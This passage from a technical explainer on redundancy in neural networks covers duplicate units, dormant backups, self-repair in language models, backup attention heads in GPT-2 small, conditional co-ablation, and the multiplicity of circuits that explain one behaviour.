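| Rescaled clones | Incoming weights and biases in the same proportions | Compare the weights after adjusting for their size |
| Same function on the data | The same or proportional values on the inputs tested | Correlate the activations |
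| Dormant backup | The ability to do the same job when one of them fails | Remove them together |

For rescaled clones, a common measure is cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the weights. With u and v for the lists of incoming weights and biases of two units:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

The disguised loan units have the lists (1, −1) and (2, −2). Their cosine similarity is 4 / (√2 × √8) = 1, the highest possible value. The comparison should include the bias because a unit that computes ReLU(m − 3) has the same incoming weight as ReLU(m − 1) but doesn't respond until the fourth missed payment. With the biases included, the similarity of these two units is 0.89.

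A similarity of −1 means that two lists point in opposite directions. ReLU units with opposite weights are not copies of each other. For example, in the earlier network that returns the larger of two numbers, the units for a − b and b − a have opposite weights and are never active at the same time.

**Units with different weights can still do the same thing on all available data.** Suppose every missed payment in a bank's records led to one late fee. One unit reads the number of missed payments and another reads the number of fees. The cosine similarity of their weights is only 0.5, but their activations are identical for every past applicant. If someone removes the first unit, the network will still penalize these applicants through their fees. The two units would respond differently only if the bank waived a fee, which never happened in these records.

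Comparing units two at a time can miss redundancy spread over several units. If a unit's activation is always the sum of the activations of two independent units with equal variance, its correlation with each is only about 0.71, even though the two together determine it completely. Casper and colleagues therefore count a unit as redundant if its activations are a linear combination of those of other units in the layer. High correlation can also mislead, because two units with similar activations may feed into different later computations.

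A dormant backup is harder to find because it may show no activity at all. Suppose the loan network has its original unit A, with outgoing weight 3, and a later unit D with the same outgoing weight:

- A = ReLU(m − 1)
- D = ReLU(m − 1 − A)

For an applicant with three missed payments, A is 2 and D is ReLU(3 − 1 − 2) = 0, so the score is 6. If someone sets A to zero, D becomes 2 and the score is still 6. Setting only D to zero has no effect, but setting both to zero lowers the score to 0.

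D is zero for every applicant as long as A works, so an analyst might dismiss it as a dead unit. Its correlation with A is undefined because a correlation requires both values to vary. Removing components in pairs would expose D, but a network with 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs. Language models also contain parts that compensate for others after an ablation, though usually less neatly than D does.

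### How an account of the internals can hide a copy

An explanation of a network's internal components can hide copies by giving several components one label. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping values that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. It lets the tester first rewrite the network in any form that gives the same output on every input. The tester could merge the two disguised loan units into one unit with outgoing weight 3, and an explanation of the merged network could pass even though the original network has two units.

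When several components compute the same feature, the tester can treat them as a single node, with replacement values all taken from the same input, or as separate nodes, whose replacement values can come from different inputs.

This choice can affect the result. Suppose two components estimate an applicant's income X. One is too high by an amount N, the other is too low by the same amount, and N varies between applicants. The network takes the average:

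((X + N) + (X − N)) / 2 = X

If both replacement values come from one other applicant with the same income, the errors still cancel and the explanation passes the test. If the values come from two different applicants, the errors no longer cancel and performance falls. These components are two halves of one mechanism, and neither can replace the other. Two copies would pass both versions of the test. A good score for a single node labelled "income" therefore doesn't show whether the node stands for one component, two copies or two halves.

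An explanation can also have more nodes than the network has components. If later parts of the network use one component in different ways, causal scrubbing allows the tester to duplicate that component in the diagram. We therefore can't determine how many mechanisms a network has by counting the nodes in its explanation.

**Other methods find a copy and then discard it.** ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, looks for a circuit by removing connections that have little effect on a chosen behaviour. A similar search that removed whole components from the two-path network would discard A if it tested A first, because B preserves the output. It would then keep B, since removing both would change the output. If it tested B first, it would keep A instead. Both circuits are sufficient and minimal, so the order of the search determines which one the researcher reports.

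### How hard is it to search for copies?

Exact copies in a single layer are cheap to find. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, gives a complete method for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Tanh is an S-shaped activation function whose output changes sign when its input does. A network of this kind contains an unnecessary unit if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

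- A unit has an outgoing weight of zero, so it contributes nothing.
- A unit has incoming weights of zero, so it contributes a constant that the output's bias can absorb.
- Two units have the same incoming weights and bias, so one unit can replace them with the sum of their outgoing weights.
- Two units have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases, so one unit can replace them with the difference of their outgoing weights.

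A program can sort the units by their incoming weights and biases, after reversing signs where necessary, so that copies end up next to each other. For h units, this takes time proportional to h × log h. Sorting 1,000 units takes roughly 10,000 steps, while checking every pair would take 499,500 comparisons.

The same sort would find rescaled ReLU clones if the program first divided each unit's incoming weights and bias by their overall length. It would still miss some kinds of redundancy, and Farrugia-Roberts notes that other activation functions and multi-layer networks allow kinds that nobody has catalogued.

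Trained networks are more likely to contain near copies of units than exact copies, and near copies are harder to count. Farrugia-Roberts defines the proximate rank of a network as the smallest number of hidden units it could need if we can change each weight and bias by up to ε. A fast method groups the units by going through them in order. Each unit joins a group if it is within ε of that group's first unit, and otherwise starts a new group.

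This method can overestimate the number of units needed. Suppose ε is 0.1 and three units have equal biases and incoming weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. If the program processes them in that order, the second unit joins the first, but the third is too far from the first and starts a new group. If the program starts with 1.1, all three fit into one group.

The fast method needs at most about h² steps. Deciding whether a network can be reduced to a given number of units within ε is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Casper and colleagues point out that it is NP-hard, and so at least as difficult, to find the largest set of units that someone can delete while keeping a given share of the network's answers unchanged.

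These results describe the worst case. Farrugia-Roberts warns against overstating them, since people routinely find good solutions to NP-complete problems and the cases that arise in real networks may be easy. The fast method can also show that a network has some redundancy by finding near copies. If it finds none, the network may still have units that do the same job with very different weights.

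### Copies that form during training

Exact copies would almost never arise from randomly chosen weights, but training can push separate neurons towards the same weights.

Xu and colleagues use the term condensation for when the weights of many neurons come to point in a few shared directions. They trained a network of 100 ReLU neurons, starting from very small random weights, to imitate a function made of four ReLU pieces. The active neurons gathered into a few directions, and the number of directions grew as training continued. In a handwritten-digit recognition network that also started from unusually small weights, many of the 32 filters ended up pointing in almost the same or opposite directions.

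Those starting weights make the result hard to generalize to ordinary networks. Their examination of ResNet-18, a standard image network that other people had trained, is more relevant. The filters in its last convolutional layer clustered clearly, but those in its first layer did not. The amount of duplication can therefore differ greatly between layers of the same network.

Clones can also form after a network has learned its training data. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) followed 200 ReLU neurons trained on four data points with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The training loss reached its minimum after 447 passes through the data. The neurons' sizes levelled off at around 16,000 passes, but the neurons in two groups kept converging on common directions after that. A check for rescaled clones at pass 447 would have found fewer than a check near the end, at pass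 80,000.

Weight decay doesn't necessarily reduce a group of clones to one neuron. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias form a vector of length 2, and its outgoing weight is 2. If the penalty is the sum of the squares, it is 4 + 4 = 8. Two clones that each contribute half as much can each have an incoming vector of length √2 and an outgoing weight of √2. Their total penalty is also 2 × (2 + 2) = 8, so weight decay doesn't favor one neuron over two.

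### Redundant activations in larger networks

Studies of larger networks usually compare activations instead of weights. Casper and colleagues trained image networks at widths from a quarter to four times a standard size. They estimated how many units were redundant and how many they could remove at random before 20% of the network's answers changed. In all but two cases, doubling the width more than doubled the number of such units. Redundancy also grew in networks that had merely memorized random labels, so it isn't a sign that a network has learned something useful.

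The two measures often gave different results. Depending on the starting weights, widening a network mainly added either units that were safe to remove or units whose activations repeated those of other units. A test for removable units alone would miss much of the redundancy in the second case.

Redundant copies can help a network. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues kept random subsets of neurons from the last hidden layer of wide image networks and removed the rest without retraining. In one network, about 100 of the 512 neurons were enough to classify almost all the training images correctly. They could also reconstruct the whole layer's activations from a subset of that size, with only small errors that looked like independent noise.

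By this measure, the layer held about five copies of the same information, each spread over roughly 100 neurons. More copies still made the network more accurate on new images, much as averaging several measurements reduces their error. The copies appeared only when Doimo and colleagues used weight decay and trained the network until it made no errors on the training data.

**Large percentages of redundant neurons need careful interpretation.** In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues grouped neurons in two language models, BERT and XLNet, by the correlation of their activations. They kept one random neuron from each group and trained simple classifiers on these. Discarding 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% in XLNet did not make the classifiers less accurate.

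Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons from the data given to the classifiers, not from BERT while it processed the text, so these figures don't mean that BERT would still work with 85% of its neurons missing. The groups were also loose, since the setting used for these figures allowed neurons with correlations of only about 0.3 to share a group.

With a stricter setting, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same or adjacent layers. Some of the similarity between these neurons probably comes from the running sum that carries values from one layer to the next. A value that passes through two layers unchanged appears twice in the activations, but the network computed it only once.

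The same caution applies to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which examined LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that generates text by filling in missing tokens over several rounds. The paper found that the activations of the model's early layers were almost identical across more than 15 layers, and that its layers were more alike overall than those of Llama-3.1-8B. One extreme value explained only part of this similarity. If each layer adds very little to the running sum, the layers will look alike even though none repeats another's work.

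### Redundant neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

Removing neurons from a running model gives more direct evidence of duplicated logic. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that often influenced the same predictions. One group has six neurons in six different layers. After the word "an", they make the model favour words that start with a vowel.

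Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of these six neurons on 100 prompts. They removed the other ordinary neurons in the six layers, apart from four that influence a wide range of predictions. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change:

| Neurons removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
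|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect when it is the only one left, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, because the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace each other.

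A minimal explanation of this behaviour would leave out four of the six neurons. The two in layers 5 and 14 are enough to keep the divergence at 0.07, so a researcher could reasonably report only those. But removing both to disable the behaviour would give a divergence of only 0.65, compared with 4.56 from removing all six, because the other four would still produce much of the behaviour.

The rest of the model doesn't seem to contain another full backup. In a separate test on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", Shilov and colleagues removed only the six neurons, and the median divergence was 4.99. Some predictions hardly changed, such as "example" after "to give you an", so the model must have another way to complete common phrases.

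Not every group is redundant. In a group that helps the model copy words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. It is unclear how common redundant voting is. Across all the groups they found, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer for only 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They also examined neurons only at the last token of each prompt, so they would have missed copies that work earlier in the text.

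## Why does removing one component fail to reveal its duplicate, and what does reveal it?

A component with a dormant backup can look unimportant, because removing either one alone changes little. To find the duplicate, researchers have to remove the first component and then test the others while it is missing.

### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known example comes from the circuit Wang and colleagues described in 2022, which GPT-2 small uses to choose between names such as Mary and John. Researchers call the task indirect object identification because the correct answer, Mary, is the person John gives something to.

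Wang and colleagues first looked for the heads that write the answer. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change affect the final scores only through paths that bypass other heads. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the correct name's lead the most. These "name movers" attend strongly to the correct name and copy whatever name they attend to.

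Several other jobs in the circuit had more than one head, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search with the three heads missing, they found other heads writing the answer.

They kept eight of these as "backup name movers". Each had an effect of more than 2%, a cut-off they described as arbitrary, and did not belong to another group. Only four of the eight behave much like the name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, and the remaining two attend mainly to the repeated name.

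Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the same three heads and reported a fall of 0.28 from a logit difference of 2.57, or about 11%. In the earlier experiment, 5% of 3.56 is about 0.18. The experiments differed in two ways:

- **The sentences.** Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, and Gong and colleagues used one. This probably explains the different starting values, since both describe the intact model.
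- **The replacement value.** Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences. Gong and colleagues used zero, which also removes anything the head writes every time.

Either difference could explain the larger drop. The figure also varies within the 2026 paper, where another experiment gives a fall from 2.58 to 2.36. In all three cases, the model keeps roughly 90% or more of its lead without the heads that normally write the answer.

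Removing the groups separately and together shows how much a test of one group misses:

| Heads removed | Fall in logit difference | Sum of the falls when removed one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Eight backups | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All eleven | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Removing all eleven heads does almost twice the damage that the individual tests predict. But about half of the original lead remains, so other heads must also be able to favour the correct name.

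Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads directly adds to the logit difference:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups roughly triple their contribution, but they account for only about half of the recovery among the heads. The rest comes from heads outside the backup group, some of which normally work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues had found two such "negative name movers", which lowered the correct name's score less once the name movers were removed, and one of them began to raise it.

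### Self-repair beyond one task

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might have caused the backups. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could train the network to work with parts missing. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers while models recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated. They named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers, which consist of ordinary neurons, lower the score of the token the model rates most likely. Most removals affected only a few later layers.

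Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then tested single heads on ordinary text. They compared two quantities for the correct next token. One is the head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to that token's logit. The other is the change in the logit when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. They defined:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

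Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They found self-repair for many heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text, and also in other model families. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model overcorrected, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

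Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. No attention head or MLP layer comes after them in that model, so no later component could have compensated for their removal.

### Compensation without a second copy

Part of the explanation is normalization. Before a language model converts its final running sum into logits, it divides the sum by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the sum smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that is left. With S for the divisor before removal and S′ for the divisor after it, Rushing and Nanda derive, for a head in the last layer:

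change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This is less than half the expected drop of 0.5, even though no other component changed its output.

How often the divisor shrinks depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% with its average output, and on all of them with zero.

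Normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average, across many layers. Rushing and Nanda also describe this figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored half of a head's effect, for example, normalization's 30% would be 60% of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda had to limit extreme values to compute the average, and they recommend treating it as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement.

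A second cause is that some later neurons partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. The difference of 0.7 counts as self-repair under the definition, even though the neuron never performed the head's function.

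Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons were often responsible for much of it. In Llama-7B, they removed one late head and ranked the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer by how much each compensated. The top neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons compensated also depended on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

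A small effect from removing a component therefore does not prove that the network has a duplicate. The component may have a backup, but the effect may also be small because of normalization, because a neuron stops cancelling, or because the component does little.

### Removing the main components first

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues introduced, looks for components that become important after others fail. An analyst first supplies a main set of components, such as the three name movers. The method then removes every other component, or candidate, twice: once with the main set present and once with it missing. The candidate's score is:

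score = E(effect with the main set removed) − E(effect with the main set present)

E is the average squared change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. It does not count changes that shift every logit equally. A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

We can calculate the score on a small network with two paths, like the earlier example in which either component was enough. Let A be the main path, B the backup and N a component that nothing else uses. All three have the value 1, and:

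logit difference = 3 × (A + (1 − A) × B)

| Components set to zero | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| A | 3 |
| B | 3 |
| N | 3 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and N | 3 |

Removing B changes the logit difference by 0 if A is present and by 3 if A is missing. If we use the squared change in the logit difference as E, B scores 3² − 0² = 9. Removing N never changes the logit difference, so N scores 0.

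While A is present, the usual measurements can't distinguish B from N. Both have the value 1, removing either has no effect, and the output's slope with respect to each is zero. Gong and colleagues use a network of this form to prove that no score based only on these three measurements, taken for each component separately on the intact network, can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't help. The proof doesn't rule out methods that read the weights or compare components with each other.

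The method removes the whole main set at once because smaller removals may not reveal a duplicate. If A₁, A₂ and B can each produce the answer alone, removing any two of them changes nothing, so removing B has an effect only when A₁ and A₂ are both already missing. Gong and colleagues prove that removing the main set changes a candidate's effect by the sum of all the candidate's interactions with that set, including those that involve several components at once.

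Supplying the main set also reduces the computation needed. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs. With three heads in the main set, the method needs about 283 runs of the model on each prompt to score the other 141 heads.

### How well the method finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether the method ranked the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidates. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking averages 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

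| Ranking method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The third method does worse than conditional co-ablation because it also gives high ranks to heads that were important all along.

Despite the score of 0.941, only four of the eight documented backups are among the method's top eight heads, and about six are in its top 20. Some of the other highly ranked heads may also be backups, since Wang and colleagues chose their cut-off arbitrarily.

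The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything, by looking for heads that attend to the correct name and can copy names but contribute little in the intact model. On the five heads they found, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983, compared with 0.444 for removing heads one at a time.

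Ranking heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers nearly matched the original list, with a ROC-AUC of 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the method compares heads with each other. It can identify candidates with little compute, but a correlation can't show whether one head will take over when another fails.

**Adding the top heads to the circuit made it respond more like the full model.** In a version of the completeness test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the full model and the circuit. They defined incompleteness as the gap between the two resulting changes in logit difference.

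| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
| With the method's top eight added | 0.24 |
| The circuit as Wang and colleagues documented it | 0.30 |

The improvement supports the method, but incompleteness alone isn't enough to identify the backups. Adding the eight heads that had the largest effects once the name movers were removed lowered incompleteness further, to 0.18, but only one of those heads was a documented backup.

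### The analyst has to know where to start

Conditional co-ablation identifies what takes over if a given set of components fails. Someone has to specify that set first, so the method cannot find a main set and its backups together.

An incomplete set of heads can still score well. With only one of the three name movers in the main set, the ROC-AUC was 0.94. But adding one unrelated head to the full set lowered it to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

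Starting from the wrong main set can produce a ranking worse than chance. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for those most similar to the name movers in depth, in the damage their removal caused, and in how much it changed the model's output. Using the 16 closest matches as main sets gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, where chance is 0.5. The method had therefore not simply found heads that respond to any damage of that size. But an analyst who starts from the wrong components still gets a ranked list and can't tell from the list alone that it is wrong.

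The evidence is weaker for other models because nobody has documented which of their heads are backups. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from six families, ranging from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. Each model read a sequence of random tokens twice, and they measured how well it predicted the second copy. They used the four strongest induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences, as the main set. They then removed these together with the ten heads the method ranked highest.

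On all eight models, the damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times that from removing ten random heads. But random heads are an easy comparison. Removing the heads that mattered most when removed alone did more damage on three of the eight models. Gong and colleagues also tried removing the models' next-strongest induction heads, which did more damage on three.

In a further test on GPT-2 small, they checked whether the scores predicted how much each head contributed to recovery. Across 12 combinations of task wording and main set, the rank correlation was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. The results suggest that the method has some ability to predict recovery in general, but its strong performance on GPT-2's name movers may not carry over to other behaviours.

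### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

If a group of components is small enough, researchers can test every combination without knowing in advance which components form the main set. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with groups of 12 neurons, which have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets.

A demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire prompted the study. Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, while removing 18 random neurons made little difference. Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether different neurons could also produce it. He used smaller models and his own groups of neurons, so his results don't test Goodfire's 18.

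Yavuz wrote questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. He copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into a run on the full question. He counted the answer as flipped if the model then gave "Simba" a higher score than "Scar".

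| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by each of two subsets with no shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer, and flipping one rarely required the full group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

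In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group flipped the answer, someone who found one successful subset and reasonably called it the mechanism would have missed a separate subset that could also flip the answer. Yavuz identified these separate subsets from the scores and did not check what text the models produced with them. He did check the text for four successful four-neuron subsets for the *Lion King* question in Qwen, but all four shared the same two neurons.

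**Two separate subsets that flip an answer aren't necessarily two copies of the same logic.** Suppose "Scar" leads by 2 points and each of the 12 neurons can lower the lead by 0.5. Any five neurons will flip the answer, so two groups of five with no neurons in common can each flip it, even if every neuron does something different. If the lead is 4 points, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine overlap.

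Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the original lead was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. He chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so this difference is a suggestion to test further. The neurons' effects also mostly added up, with few strong interactions between pairs. The effects of two complete copies should not add up, because changing either one would have the full effect and changing both would add nothing.

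Testing every subset is therefore thorough only within the chosen group. It can't find a backup among the neurons Yavuz did not select, and he favoured neurons with a strong effect of their own, whereas a dormant backup has little or no effect of its own.

### When zeroing and swapping disagree

In the first part of his study, Yavuz examined 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B using ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting the neurons to zero lowered the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the 12 neurons also had a similar effect on reworded and new questions. By the usual standards, they seemed to be part of how the model identifies capitals.

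But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the lead barely changed. The values were nearly the same on every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. Setting them to zero removed a constant that the rest of the model relied on, but there was no sign that it removed information about any particular city.

Swapping probably had a small effect because it barely changed the component's value, so there was nothing for a backup to repair. Without the second experiment, a researcher could also have wrongly concluded that a backup had taken over. Before looking for a backup, researchers should check how much the intervention changed the component's value.

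### True duplicates or side effects?

Ablation can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that the network's response may be hard to interpret. They first assumed that the models' self-repair was purposeful, but changed their view when they saw how much of it came from normalization. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization divisor fixed.

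Gong and colleagues tested the effects of normalization and the choice of zero on GPT-2 small. When they fixed the normalization divisor at its original value, the documented backups kept about 81% of the growth in their effects, and the ROC-AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. When they used average, randomly sampled or artificial values instead of zero, the ROC-AUCs were between 0.961 and 0.974. Normalization and the choice of zero therefore cannot explain most of what the backups do.

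Weakening the name movers gradually gave similar evidence. Reducing their output by a quarter increased the average effect of removing a backup from 0.047 to 0.062, and the effect rose steadily to 0.104 when the name movers were completely removed. If the backups responded only to an extreme and unnatural state, they should have stayed inactive until the name movers were almost gone.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the recovery depends on the backups' response by removing the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27 on average, but this varied so much that the comparison is not very precise. Holding the method's own top eight heads fixed lowered it by 0.90, although only half of them were documented backups, which again suggests that other heads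 contribute to the recovery.

**The strongest sign of a duplicate is that a component does the same job as another without any intervention.** Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text. The heads also began to do so when the researchers gave them the running sum that the name movers normally receive. Gong and colleagues found that, in the intact model, the backups attend to the correct name about six times as strongly as other heads. The backups seem to have the ability already, and removing the name movers triggers it.

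Rushing and Nanda offer a possible explanation for why such heads exist. Each layer may refine a draft answer held in the running sum. The first head that can move the name does so and leaves a signal that keeps later heads with the same ability inactive. If someone removes the first head, the signal never appears and a later head moves the name, so no part of the model needs to have developed as a backup. Rushing and Nanda call this idea speculative and note evidence against it, including an informal observation that induction heads did not seem to show self-repair.

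*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) challenges the backup account more directly. It argues that heads already oppose each other in the intact model, though much of the earlier work identified compensating heads only after deleting others. It identifies seven heads in the name-moving task that follow its proposed rule for how heads respond to an intervention, and describes all seven as counterweights. A counterweight opposes another head's output, and does so less when that output disappears.

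The two accounts can both be partly right. About half of the recovery that Gong and colleagues measured among the heads came from heads outside the backup group. Together, those heads had been working against the correct answer, so counterweights could explain much of that half. Counterweights are a less natural explanation for the four backups that attend to the correct name and copy it, as the name movers do.

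Someone who removes a component to learn whether the network holds the same logic twice has to separate backups from counterweights and normalization, since only a backup contains a second copy. But someone who deletes a head to stop an unwanted behaviour has to deal with all three. The edited model still normalizes its running sum and still has its counterweights, so the behaviour can persist even if there is no duplicate.

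## When several circuits explain one behaviour, does the network contain several mechanisms?

Finding several circuits for one behaviour doesn't show that a network contains several mechanisms. The circuits may be separate copies or different subsets of one larger mechanism. Some may give the right answer only because the experimenter has switched off the rest of the network.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

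In very small networks, researchers can count all the explanations that pass a test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 "perfect" circuits, which still gave the right answer every time.

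They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. One neuron can allow more than one reading. Suppose a neuron outputs a + b:

| a | b | Neuron | "True" means above 0.5 | "True" means above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false | false |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | true | false |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | true | false |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | true | true |

The neuron computes "a or b" with the lower cut-off and "a and b" with the higher one. Both readings fit all of its activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

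Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. For example, a program can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". They tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to neurons with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Each algorithm had at least one perfect match, so the test could not show which one the network used.

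The number of explanations grew quickly when they trained wider networks on a range of logic gates:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Median number, starting from circuits | Median number, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons. Training a network on more gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

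A larger network, which Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had the same problem. They searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts don't measure how many mechanisms a network contains. Adding a connection that never changes the answer turns one working circuit into another. Similarly, the neuron in the table has two readings, but it only adds a and b. The results do show that passing the usual tests is weak evidence for any particular explanation. Simplicity could not single out one explanation in these networks either.

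### A search that penalizes overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that language models also support one behaviour in several ways. Their main example is GPT-2 small's choice between two names. Their circuits are sets of connections between components, and each circuit has to work when every connection outside it is set to zero.

The search gives each connection e a number pₑ between 0 and 1, which rises or falls as the search decides whether to keep that connection. Once a first search has produced a circuit R, a second search minimizes:

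- loss = task error + λₛ × size + λ_c × incompleteness + λₒ × overlap
- overlap = (1 / |E|) × Σ pₑ, summed over every connection e in R

Here |E| is the number of connections in the model, and each λ sets the weight of its term. The incompleteness term penalizes a circuit if the model can still do the task without it. The overlap term is new and pushes the second search away from connections the first one chose.

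The search found two circuits that each did the task perfectly:

| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct name scores higher than the other one, so guessing would give 50%. Of the 2,351 connections in either circuit, 96 (4.1%) are in both. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. By their count, GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections, so two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. A and B share about twice as many, although that is still very few.

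Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly about grammar, the penalized search found pairs of circuits that overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%. Every circuit in these pairs was at least 91.3% accurate.

A and B differ mostly in the connections between components. Each circuit uses more than two-thirds of the model's components, and the two sets of components overlap by 64.2%. An analyst who compared only the heads and layers in each circuit would think the circuits much more alike than they are.

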